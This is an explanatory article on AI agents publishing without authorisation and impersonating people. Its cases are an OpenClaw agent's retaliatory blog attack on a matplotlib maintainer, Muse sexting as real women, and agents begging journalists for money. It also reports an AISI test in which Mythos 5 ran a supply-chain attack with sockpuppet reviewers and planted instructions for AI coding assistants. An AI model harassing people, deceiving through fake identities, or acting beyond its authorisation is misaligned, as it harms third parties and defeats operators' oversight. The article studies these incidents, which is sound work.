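# Unauthorised Public Messages and Impersonation by AI Systems

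## What counts as an AI system publishing without permission

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, to carry out many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some of those steps produce public messages, such as forum replies, blog posts, voice messages or videos, often because someone asked for them. Unsanctioned publication is when an AI system makes public a message that neither its operator nor its developer approved. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it accounts and instructions, and lets it run. The developer is the company that trained the model.

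Impersonation, which means presenting a message as coming from someone who did not send it, is a separate fault from publishing without permission. An agent can post without permission while identifying itself accurately, and it can sign a false name because its operator told it to.

### How a model becomes a publisher

A language model by itself produces text and stops. With a chatbot, as Yao points out in *Acting with AI* (2026), the user reads the draft of an email and decides whether to send it. An agent told to book a flight may compare airlines, enter the payment details and finish the booking with no further word from the user. Publishing works the same way. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, the steps are these:

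1. The operator connects the program to a model. That model usually belongs to another company: IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as examples. Developer and operator are therefore usually different parties.
2. The operator switches on tools. In the words of OpenClaw's *Media overview*, which covers speech, images, music and video, "the agent decides when to use them". According to OpenClaw's *Video generation*, the agent also picks the outside video service automatically from those the operator has configured.
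3. The operator supplies accounts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each with an email account and access to the chat service Discord.
4. The operator writes standing instructions. These are text files, among them a personality file that describes the agent's character and rules, and the program feeds them to the model on every turn. The agent can edit the files itself.
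5. Something wakes the agent. An incoming message will do, and so will a timer: by default OpenClaw prompts the agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist. If the model's output at that point includes a command to a posting tool, the message is public.

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university laboratory's introduction for newcomers, describes the main difference between an OpenClaw agent and a chatbot as the agent's ability to keep running whether or not anyone is talking to it. But Shapira and colleagues found that timers often failed to fire, that people started most of the agents' actions, and that agents told to act on their own mostly asked for instructions. Their trial took place around February 2026 on early software, so it is weak evidence about agents now. It is still a good reason not to assume that a post from an agent's account began with the agent.

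Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop has set up an agent to answer customers' messages. On Monday night a timer starts the agent, and it posts a claim on the shop's public page that the shop's assistant answered 412 questions last week and satisfied every customer. The owner sees the post in the morning, is mildly pleased, and adds "keep customers posted" to the instruction file. On Wednesday the agent publishes an audio message in which a synthetic voice, presented as Dana from the service desk, explains that answers are slow because the assistant needs a better model. Nobody named Dana works at the shop. The owner adds another instruction, "no more recordings without asking me". On Friday the agent posts a video anyway. It shows the owner's face, uses a copy of the owner's voice made from the voicemail greeting, and assures customers that a person checks every answer the assistant gives,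 although nobody checks any of them.

### Who composed it, who authorised it, whose name is on it

The question "Who said that?" can refer to any of three roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished in 1981. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the party whose position the words express and who answers for them. A politician reading out a speechwriter's text is animator and principal but not author. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies this scheme to AI text. Parties can also share a role. When the BBC cut a phrase from its recording of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman, it became, on the paper's account, a joint principal of the broadcast version.

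In the last of these roles, Goffman's principal both lends a name to the words and stands behind them. A politician with a speechwriter does both, because the politician has read the speech. But an agent can put someone's name to words that person has never seen. So it helps to ask separately who composed a message, who authorised it, and in whose name it appeared. For the bicycle shop, the answers are as follows.

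| Message | Who composed it | Who authorised it | In whose name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's text | The model, working from the owner's instructions | Nobody: the owner had allowed replies and never thought about announcements | The shop |
| Wednesday's audio | The model wrote the words; a speech tool made the voice | The owner, in part: "keep customers posted" covers an update, hardly an invented employee | "Dana", who does not exist |
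| Friday's video | The model wrote the words; speech and video tools made the rest from the owner's voice and face | Nobody: the owner had forbidden it | The owner |

The answers about composition barely differ from row to row, but all the other answers do. Knowing that an AI system wrote a message therefore helps very little in determining whether anyone allowed it. Composition is also a matter of degree. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* is proposed guidance for open-source software projects and is still under review. Under this guidance, an agent labels its contribution "Assisted-by" if a person decided the substance and "Generated-by" if the agent originated it.

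For scholarly papers, O'Driscoll and McGreal leave accountability with the person who decides which AI text to keep and then submits it. This works when someone makes that decision, but in the shop nobody did.

A person authorises an agent through a delegation, which permits certain kinds of action for a limited time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways an agent can exceed a delegation: using a permission the person never granted, spending past a budget, or continuing after the time has run out. Owning an agent is not the same as authorising what it does. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a default file of working rules, includes a similar line in a passage on assigning work sessions to people: "Ownership records responsibility, not authorization."

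Recipients see none of this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an organisation dealing with a customer's unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority goes, or whether the agent is still the one the customer configured. Anyone watching the shop's video on Friday lacks the same information.

### Forbidden, never considered, or loosely permitted

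The clearest case is a post that breaks a rule. Under the rule "Do not publish" in the Apache Software Foundation draft, the agent writes its text to a drafts directory and reports that a person must send it. A named person then sends it. According to the draft, telling a human to review does not stop an agent from posting, but telling the agent does. That is optimistic, because the instruction is only text that the model reads, and an agent that has an account's password can still post from it.

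Monday's text broke no rule, because the owner had written none, but it was still unsanctioned because nobody had approved it. How many posts fall into this gap depends heavily on the default instructions, and OpenClaw has published two versions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* requires the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, and before "anything that leaves the machine". The template with the line on ownership is looser. It lets the agent do whatever the user asked for, including posting, and requires it to ask only before public actions the user did not request. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default personality file, repeats the looser rule. The strict rule would make the shop's agent ask before every reply to a customer, which defeats the purpose of having it, and I suspect most owners would soon relax the rule. Under the looser rule, the agent would still have to ask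 before sending Monday's text, but arguably not before Wednesday's recording, because the owner had by then asked for updates.

Cases in which the owner gave broad permission are hard to classify, and one occurred in a laboratory trial by Shapira and colleagues. An agent named Ash had agreed to keep a fictional password secret for a researcher who was not its owner. When the researcher pressed Ash to delete the related email, Ash wiped its own local mail set-up. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash posted a long account of the affair on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents. The account revealed that the secret existed, but not the password itself. The owner had authorised a post about the day, but it is much less clear whether he had authorised one with this content.

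Yao offers a way to think about this, by separating an authorised goal from an unauthorised means. In a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Access to Davos was the authorised goal; the payment was a means that nobody had put to Heyneman. Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's log:

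- Did a person set a goal?
- Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Did the act fall within the permissions granted?
- Did it cross a high-risk line, such as affecting third parties or being irreversible, without confirmation?

On this approach "send replies autonomously" does not license an agent to make up damaging allegations about someone and send them out.

The test gives a split result for Wednesday's recording. A message about slow answers serves the owner's wish to keep customers informed, but the owner never agreed to the invention of a member of staff. This seems right to me, although it lets an operator who grants wide permissions disown whatever turns out badly. Yao responds that knowingly granting wide autonomy counts against the operator, which makes legal liability relevant.

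### Whom an agent can claim to be

Impersonating a named person is the most familiar kind of unauthorised publishing. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI authors of research, cites a case documented by Spinellis in 2025, in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without their knowledge. Agents do not always comply with requests to impersonate someone. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, one of the researchers asked an agent to send an email that would appear to come from the researcher's own Gmail address. The agent refused, and kept refusing when the researcher called it an experiment with no victim.

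An agent can also borrow the authority of an organisation or a role. In the same trial, a researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake "System Broadcast" that looked like an official software update and contained hidden instructions for other agents that read it. The agent decoded the hidden text and also refused to post the message. Monday's text from the shop is a milder and more awkward case, because the agent legitimately speaks for the shop when it answers a customer.

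Dana is an invented identity that the agent presents as a person independent of itself. *AICID* warns that such identities could inflate citation counts, manufacture credentials for peer reviewers, or create a false appearance of scientific consensus. These are predictions, offered without a count of actual cases.

The broadest kind of impersonation is passing for a human being in general. An AI system can do this without using a false name, simply by not disclosing that it is an AI where readers expect a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. OpenClaw's default files instruct an agent to speak as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to post on the user's behalf, but they do not instruct it to tell the group that an AI system is writing. I would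 not call every case of non-disclosure impersonation, because it depends on what the audience has reason to assume. A customer using a shop's help window at three in the morning has less reason to assume that a person is writing than an editor on Wikipedia does.

Technical definitions of impersonation can be much narrower. Ramil and colleagues define impersonating an agent as presenting credentials that the attacker does not control. By that definition, the bicycle shop's agent impersonated no one, because it posted everything, including the video of the owner, from an account it was entitled to use.

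### What agents publish about themselves

All three of the shop's messages were about the agent itself, and real agents produce a lot of this kind of text. They write about their nature, their needs (such as money or a better model), their achievements, who made them and what the maker intended, and their grievances. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) opens with Tom, an agent that Wikipedia blocked from editing. Tom then blogged that editors had asked whether a human was behind the account instead of discussing its edits, and that the site's policies "assume a person". The post both airs a grievance and describes the agent's nature.

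Claims about results are the easiest to check. Ash reported that the researcher's secret was gone, but the owner looked in the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Claims about an agent's nature are harder to check, partly because the agent may not be the source of the words. The default personality file in OpenClaw begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that publicly announces it is becoming someone may be repeating its instructions, in which case the person who wrote the file helped compose the message. Lewis sets aside the question of consciousness and treats such posts as the output of a loop that reads and rewrites its own files, which is enough for judging who published what.

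### Deepfakes and bot campaigns

A deepfake is a synthetic recording of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A bot campaign is a set of automated accounts that somebody runs to push a message. In both cases, a person picked the message and wanted to mislead the audience, so an investigator can look for that person and a motive. The shop's video on Friday would look exactly like a deepfake to a customer, but nobody chose it. An investigator would find only a permission that was too loose or a rule that failed.

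It can be hard to tell an agent publishing without permission from a person misusing an agent. In an attack by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher took the Discord display name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel with the agent. Ash had caught the same trick in an existing channel because the researcher's account number had not changed, but in the new one it accepted the name as proof. The researcher then reported a fabricated emergency about a man called "Haman Harasha" and ordered Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and other people too. Only an unrelated suspension kept the accusation off Moltbook. A person directed the smear from start to finish, but Ash's operator had authorised none of it, and recipients saw only an urgent warning from Ash.

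The opposite mistake is to treat an act as the agent's own decision when its operator ordered it. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes an agent's attack on a software maintainer. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Timestamps can establish that a machine did the posting, but not that nobody asked it to. Lewis used a dataset of 290,251 Moltbook posts and 1.8 million comments, with timestamps finer than a second, to identify three agents whose timing patterns rule out a person operating them by hand. But a standing instruction written a week earlier would leave the same pattern.

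### The kinds of evidence

Cases reported by victims, operators and journalists are the only direct evidence of what agents have done in public. Their main weakness is that outsiders seldom see logs of the agent's instructions, so it often remains unclear who authorised a message. Studies that measure many accounts at once provide the numbers that single cases lack, but the operators of those accounts are usually unidentified.

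Experiments on agents avoid the problem of missing logs because the experimenters wrote the instructions, but they provide little evidence of how often failures occur. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break six agents, and stated that they aimed to show that certain failures exist, not to estimate their frequency. Refusals in such trials should also be interpreted cautiously, since several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded. Experiments on audiences test whether people mistake a machine for a person or are persuaded by it, mostly with participants who know they are in a study and have nothing at stake.

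Company statements come from an interested party and leave a lot out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Statutes and court rulings settle what is lawful and who pays, but a statute doesn't show that anyone complies with it, and a ruling decides only the dispute before the court. Formal proposals offer proofs that hold only if their assumptions do. Ramil and colleagues, for example, assume that standard cryptography is secure and that every agent's action should trace back to a responsible human. Such a system could prove which agent posted the shop's recording and on whose authority, but not whether "keep customers posted" was meant to include Dana.

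## Reported cases among agents and chatbots in public use

Daniel Feenberg's objection, that nobody can call an agent autonomous without seeing its prompt, concerned an unusually well-documented case. The target was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He is an interested party, but he published the agent's activity data and set out the arguments against his own reading. The agent also left its own public record.

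### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun, signing itself MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request to matplotlib on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or close. This one replaced a function for stacking arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), posted on 10 February, describes how a script first swapped all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed because the two functions handle arrays of mixed dimensions differently. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. The post is calm in tone. It lists the danger of mechanical replacements among its lessons, and the first item under "Next Steps" is to wait for a review.

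Shambaugh closed the request. After a surge of poor submissions written with AI, matplotlib had begun to require that a person who understands the code stand behind each contribution. In his second post on The Shamblog, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh also explained that he had found the speed-up himself and written it up so that a beginner could learn from the task, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

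The agent then looked up Shambaugh. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands it used, including one that fetched his GitHub profile and another that searched for all his contributions to matplotlib. The search found at least seven accepted performance improvements, including one of 25 per cent. The agent compared that with the 36 per cent improvement it had measured for its own change, and used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy.

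The agent wrote a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to the post, Shambaugh had felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and had closed the request to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh found that the post presented made-up details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was better than this. The agent linked to the post under the closed request and commented that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the comment in a note the next day.

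The agent logged all this under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons. Its planned next steps included checking whether Shambaugh responded and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

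The agent did not impersonate Shambaugh in its attack, and its website identified it as an AI. But it used the name and face of Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. A reader of the blog identified her by running an image search on the profile photograph. Crabs and lobsters are a running joke among OpenClaw users, so the choice looks more like a pun than an attempt to hide what the agent was.

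### The operator and the personality file

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later in a statement, much of which The Shamblog reproduces. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and had set up OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. This also makes it as hard for outsiders to identify the developer of the model that wrote the attack as to identify the operator.

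By this account the agent received very little guidance. The operator told it to create its own scheduled reminders for checking mentions, finding projects, opening pull requests and answering comments. It was also to run a website and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the usual reply was something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reactions to the attack, the operator wrote "you should act more professional", and nothing else. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before it went up. (One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it make sense only if a "not" has dropped out.)

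The agent ran for six more days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions".

If the account is true, the operator had neither forbidden the attack nor specifically approved it. The operator had authorised blogging and replying in general and had explicitly waived approval, but had never considered an attack on a named person. The attack crossed one of the lines Yao draws for high-risk actions, because it affected a third party without confirmation. Yao would also count the instruction not to ask against the operator, as a knowing grant of autonomy.

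The operator also published the agent's personality file. It keeps the default file's line "You're not a chatbot" but replaces "You're becoming someone" with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private matters, then adds, "Everything else is fair game."

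Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat its safety training, often with nested role-play or strings of odd symbols, but the file contains nothing like that. A filter for malicious set-ups would probably pass it, and an operator reading it would see a slightly obnoxious coding assistant. In an interview in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Weiss (2026) asked Shambaugh how the agent could have gone so far beyond its instructions. Shambaugh replied that he did not think it had gone very far, because a model takes on whatever character its instructions describe, and the internet has plenty of examples of proud, opinionated people who lash out when somebody turns them down.

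One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, called the file malicious, reading "You're not a chatbot" as an order to pass for a human. But OpenClaw wrote that line, and every agent that kept the default file had it. Another objection in the same thread was that AI companies deliberately train their models to call out hypocrisy, so the agent's real failure was misreading why Shambaugh had closed the request. This objection has some merit, because a human newcomer whose working code was rejected because of who they were would have had a fair complaint.

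The text the operator shared also lacks OpenClaw's default rule about asking before taking public actions the user did not request, though another file may have contained it. If none did, "Everything else is fair game" and the order not to ask may have mattered more than the line about being a god.

The operator, as quoted in the Hacker News thread, could not tell "which specific model iteration" had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech, but guessed that the changes followed an early spell on Moltbook. The file instructs the agent to tell its user about any edit. Shambaugh noticed that some lines have spelling mistakes typical of a person ("Your a", "1st ammendment") while others resemble AI prose, and he suspects that a person and a model each wrote parts of the file. If the model did write "Don't stand down", it wrote part of its own instructions as well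 as the attack, and the operator approved neither text.

### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that an agent wrote and posted the attack without anyone instructing or approving it, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered it or watched and consented, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the operator. In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public records to show that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this period. A person working by hand is very unlikely to have kept this up. The writing also suggests a model, because long posts followed each other faster than anyone could have researched them and contained the kind of confident errors that models make.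 The operator's statement, by contrast, wanders, has spelling mistakes and uses a different type of apostrophe. The agent's posts also share a template, with the headings "What I Learned" and "Next Steps" appearing in both the calm report of 10 February and the log of the attack.

Like the timestamps on Moltbook, this evidence helps show who composed the post but doesn't show who wanted it. Shambaugh acknowledged this to Weiss, saying that the attack took up an hour or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

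The rest comes from the operator or from accounts the operator controlled. Nobody else can confirm that the operator gave no order, did not read the draft and sent only those short messages. Shambaugh thinks a farewell post by the agent supports the operator's version of events, because it also contains the personality file, without its last lines. But the operator had access to that blog and used it for the statement, so the two copies are not independent. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator's guidance came only after the incident. In the same comment it seemed to treat its operator and its own account as the same, and Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight.

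Willison (2026) found it plausible that an OpenClaw agent would do this unprompted, but also called it trivial to prompt one into such behaviour "while staying in full control". Feenberg, commenting under Schneier's post, went further and compared the AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for anything. A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne thought the attack broke too sharply with the tone of the agent's other posts. She suggested that an operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and retaliated in character. The post of 10 February confirms the change in tone, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. The rejection came between that post and the attack, and an agent under orders not to stand down might also have changed its tone then.

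The motive is also unclear. An operator facing public anger has reason to play down any involvement, and enthusiasm for OpenClaw gave people a reason to exaggerate what their agents did alone. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread widely, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were responsible. He argues against the idea of a prank, pointing out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else.

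His 75 per cent estimate is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and "more probable than not", the phrase he used to Weiss in March, is about the strongest claim the evidence supports. A complete log of the prompts would settle the question. Shambaugh argues that the answer makes little difference to victims, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. That is fair with regard to victims, but the answer determines whether the agent acted with authorisation. If the operator gave the order, a person used a tool to attack someone, and the agent published nothing without permission.

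### Readers who took the agent's side, and quotations nobody spoke

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account of events. He concluded that the attack had been effective.

This is a very weak measure. It is one man's impression of the comments he happened to see, without a count or a sample, and he was the person under attack. One person can post several comments, and people who comment are not typical readers. Agreeing with the agent is also different from being deceived by it, since a reader could know all the facts and still think that projects should judge code by its quality. The Decoder nevertheless dropped the words "I've seen" and reported that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy took the agent's side.

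A second AI system then fabricated quotations from Shambaugh, which the technology site Ars Technica published on 13 February in a story about the attack. One was a warning that inaccurate content can become part of a persistent public record. Two days later Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. Shambaugh had guessed that the tool made up something plausible because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI systems.

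TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports a different explanation from the reporter, Benj Edwards. He said he was ill in bed with a fever when he used an experimental tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and mistook it for the original wording without checking. Ars Technica later fired him.

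ChatGPT wrote these sentences, and a reporter and his editors published them as Shambaugh's. This was a plainer case of impersonation than the attack, although nobody meant to impersonate anyone and a person handled the text at every stage. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to about MJ Rathbun, but here it was clear who was responsible. Edwards took responsibility, the site withdrew the story, and Shambaugh remarked that the readers who complained knew whom to be unhappy with.

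### Tom on Wikipedia

The agent Tom also turned to its own blog after Wikipedia blocked it from editing. Tom admits to being a bot. In the post of 12 March 2026 that Lewis quotes, it said of the disputed articles "I wrote those articles" and "I chose them". It also complained that it could no longer reply on its talk page, where editors discuss a user's work.

Nobody seems to dispute Tom's claim "I wrote those articles". "I chose them" is a claim about authorisation, because it implies that no person picked the subjects, and only Tom's own statement supports it. The editors were right to ask about a human behind the account, and the passages Lewis quotes do not answer that question. An operator might have told Tom to write about whatever it liked, or might have supplied a list of topics. The name is an ordinary human first name with no surname, so it does not identify anyone a reader could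 hold to account.

The block stopped Tom's edits on Wikipedia, where volunteers can remove an account, but had no effect on a blog that Tom or its operator controls. MJ Rathbun likewise published its attack on a blog after its pull request was closed.

### Agents asking journalists for money

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents asking for money. The emails came from iLands, a company that describes itself as a "user-generated agent network". The agents identified themselves as AI in the subject lines. Many offered to write articles for pay, and others proposed fact-checking or the chance to "name any street on Earth".

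One agent signed itself Yun. It had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and its advertisement had drawn no orders in 26 days. It wrote that it ran on a budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to set charges for a model's work, and that every action used some of them, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture, apparently AI-generated, seems to show a child of perhaps ten or twelve.

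According to the story's headline, the agents say they will be shut down if nobody pays, sometimes while pretending to be children. In the quotes, Yun is milder, describing a budget that runs down and calling earning a matter of survival, but not saying what happens when the money runs out. The agent identifies itself as an AI in the email's subject line, so it is not claiming to be a child, but the picture invites the sympathy that a child would get. A message can mislead in this way even when it discloses that the sender is an AI.

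A model presumably composed the emails, but it is harder to tell who authorised them. If the budget works as Yun described, somebody designed it to drain, so the agents' "survival" depends on a platform rule that somebody could change. "User-generated" suggests that a customer created each agent. The platform's designer or the customer could have told the agents to write to journalists, or may only have told them to earn money and left the method open.

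*There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes a similar email to another newsroom, 404 Media, in which an agent called Kudzu did name the source of its goal. Its human creator had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but it had earned nothing. The subject line presented Kudzu as a documented case of an agent acting autonomously. Koebler blamed people who ask their agents to beg journalists for coverage. Other messages he received advertised that no humans were involved, including one from a record label that claimed to have nobody in its "creative or operational chain". An agent's statement that it acted alone is poor evidence that it did when autonomy helps to sell a product or a story.

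### Meta's Muse and two real women

Meta's chatbot Muse permits sexual conversation for adults. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* summarises tests that 404 Media published in 2026. The adult performer Vanniall had heard that fans were using chatbots to practise conversations with her, and wanted to know whether Muse would discourage bad behaviour. Muse refused to play her in an intimate scene. She then proposed "Vee", a fictional character inspired by herself, and Muse agreed on the condition that Vee had a different identity and appearance.

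Muse did not keep to its own condition. The images it produced looked almost identical to Vanniall and drew on photographs that Muse said it had found on her website and in professional shoots. They included a necklace she wears that holds her kitten's ashes. In the scene that followed, set at her convention booth, Muse portrayed the double, Vee, as welcoming a fan's sexual advances. Vanniall had based the scenario on a real experience of hers. When she objected to the likeness, Muse conceded that Vee was essentially indistinguishable from her.

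Samantha Cole, a journalist at 404 Media, told Muse to impersonate her flirting with a stranger at a party. It complied at once and became explicit after a few prompts. It also generated an image based on her public headshot, which she had not supplied. When asked whether the real Cole would approve, Muse said she probably would not.

Muse composed the words and pictures at a user's request. Meta authorised this general kind of content, arguing that the app is for adults, that such conversations are private and that it does not block legal adult behaviour. Neither permission comes from the person whose face and name appear. In these tests the user was also the woman portrayed, which makes them ethical to run, but Cole's account held little about her beyond an email address, so a stranger could probably have made the same request. The conversations were also private, so the impersonation stays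 unpublished unless a user shares the images. Vanniall worried about what fans might learn from them before meeting her in person.

Muse prioritised changing the name over changing the person. If a system treats "Vee" as somebody else, it can easily follow the wording of a rule against impersonating named individuals without following its purpose.

### From single cases to numbers

In the matplotlib case, an AI agent published an attack on a private individual, based on research into that person, and the attack stayed public while the operator did nothing to remove it. The agent had a blog and did not need approval to post. After a rejection, it used a search command to research the person. Probably nobody ordered the attack, though this has not been proven.

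Shambaugh estimated in February that OpenClaw's software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Dividing the one known attack by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those agents may never post in public and nobody knows how many attacks went unreported.

Reported cases are hard to count because several posts can describe the same incident. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents found through online posts, first split six posts about MJ Rathbun into two groups, one stressing the attack and the other a resubmission of the code under a different persona. It later corrected this to a single incident. The study also first treated five posts about Replit, a coding service whose AI tool had deleted data, as one incident, then changed this to count each post as a separate incident. By its own descriptions, however, one post was a later report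 of a database deletion and another followed up on a codebase wipe that earlier posts had covered. The correction may therefore have counted some events twice.

Uneven reporting of cases is a bigger problem than how to count them. Shambaugh told Weiss that he "totally got lucky", because the agent identified itself as an agent and did not write like a person. He also knew the technology well enough not to fear that a violent stranger was behind the post. Tom, Yun and Kudzu also identified themselves as AI systems. If an agent used a plausible human name and did not disclose that it was an AI, its target would see an angry post from a stranger and have no reason to report it as a case involving AI.

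## Reported cases from laboratories' training and testing

In July 2026, an agent used plausible human names on GitHub, where it appeared to be two people, a contributor and a reviewer who vouched for the contributor's code. The case became known because the agent was being tested and the testers had its log.

When an agent is being trained or tested, the developer or a testing body operates it and so has its instructions, a record of every action, and often its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes for itself while working through a task. These records make it far easier to tell whether anyone authorised a message, and nobody outside had them in the matplotlib case. But the organisation also decides what to release, and OpenAI confirmed one of the cases below only after outsiders had found the posts.

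### Invented colleagues in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a trial of two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

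In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the challenge and found a public software project that it wrongly took to be part of it. The maintainers, as The Record reports, had no connection with the test. The agent settled on a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the real target uses. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, covers about 34 hours:

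1. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request called "Fix crash by adding fallback", with the malicious code inside. It commented that it had reviewed the change itself and believed it was ready to merge.
2. It emailed both maintainers under made-up names, sent five file transfers, and planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. It also left a fake message from a bot, for the next AI agent to read, stating that the pull request already had approval.
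3. A GitHub user warned publicly that the request contained malware. The agent's account replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything."
4. A second account, also the agent's, announced that it had reviewed the code and could see no malware. The first account thanked it for "the independent verification".

The summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it described the margin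 as narrow in several cases.

The model composed all of these messages and nobody authorised any of them. Although the names belonged to no real person, this was a more serious impersonation than the bicycle shop's invention of Dana. Dana only made an update seem friendlier, and customers could have read it without her. The second GitHub account was useful only for its supposed independence, because open-source projects rely on a second person to check what the first one wrote. According to a company blog, Hyrax (2026), the agent modelled some of its identities on real contributors. If so, it also came close to impersonating particular people.

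One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

AISI had not forbidden any of this. It had told the agents to solve the challenge, but had not specifically told them to stay away from real people or avoid social engineering (manipulating people into granting access). AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

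Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested in Scientific American's article *AI agents went rogue again* that the deception was unsurprising: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison likewise found the attacks unsurprising given the open internet and the missing filters. Mitchell's remark explains the methods quite well, since human security testers also invent colleagues and send misleading emails. It does not explain the choice of victim, because human testers target organisations that have agreed to be tested. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems, pointed out that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent unauthorised actions and still have not managed to.

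### Ten runs in 122

AISI tested seven models over 122 runs and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8.2 per cent). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

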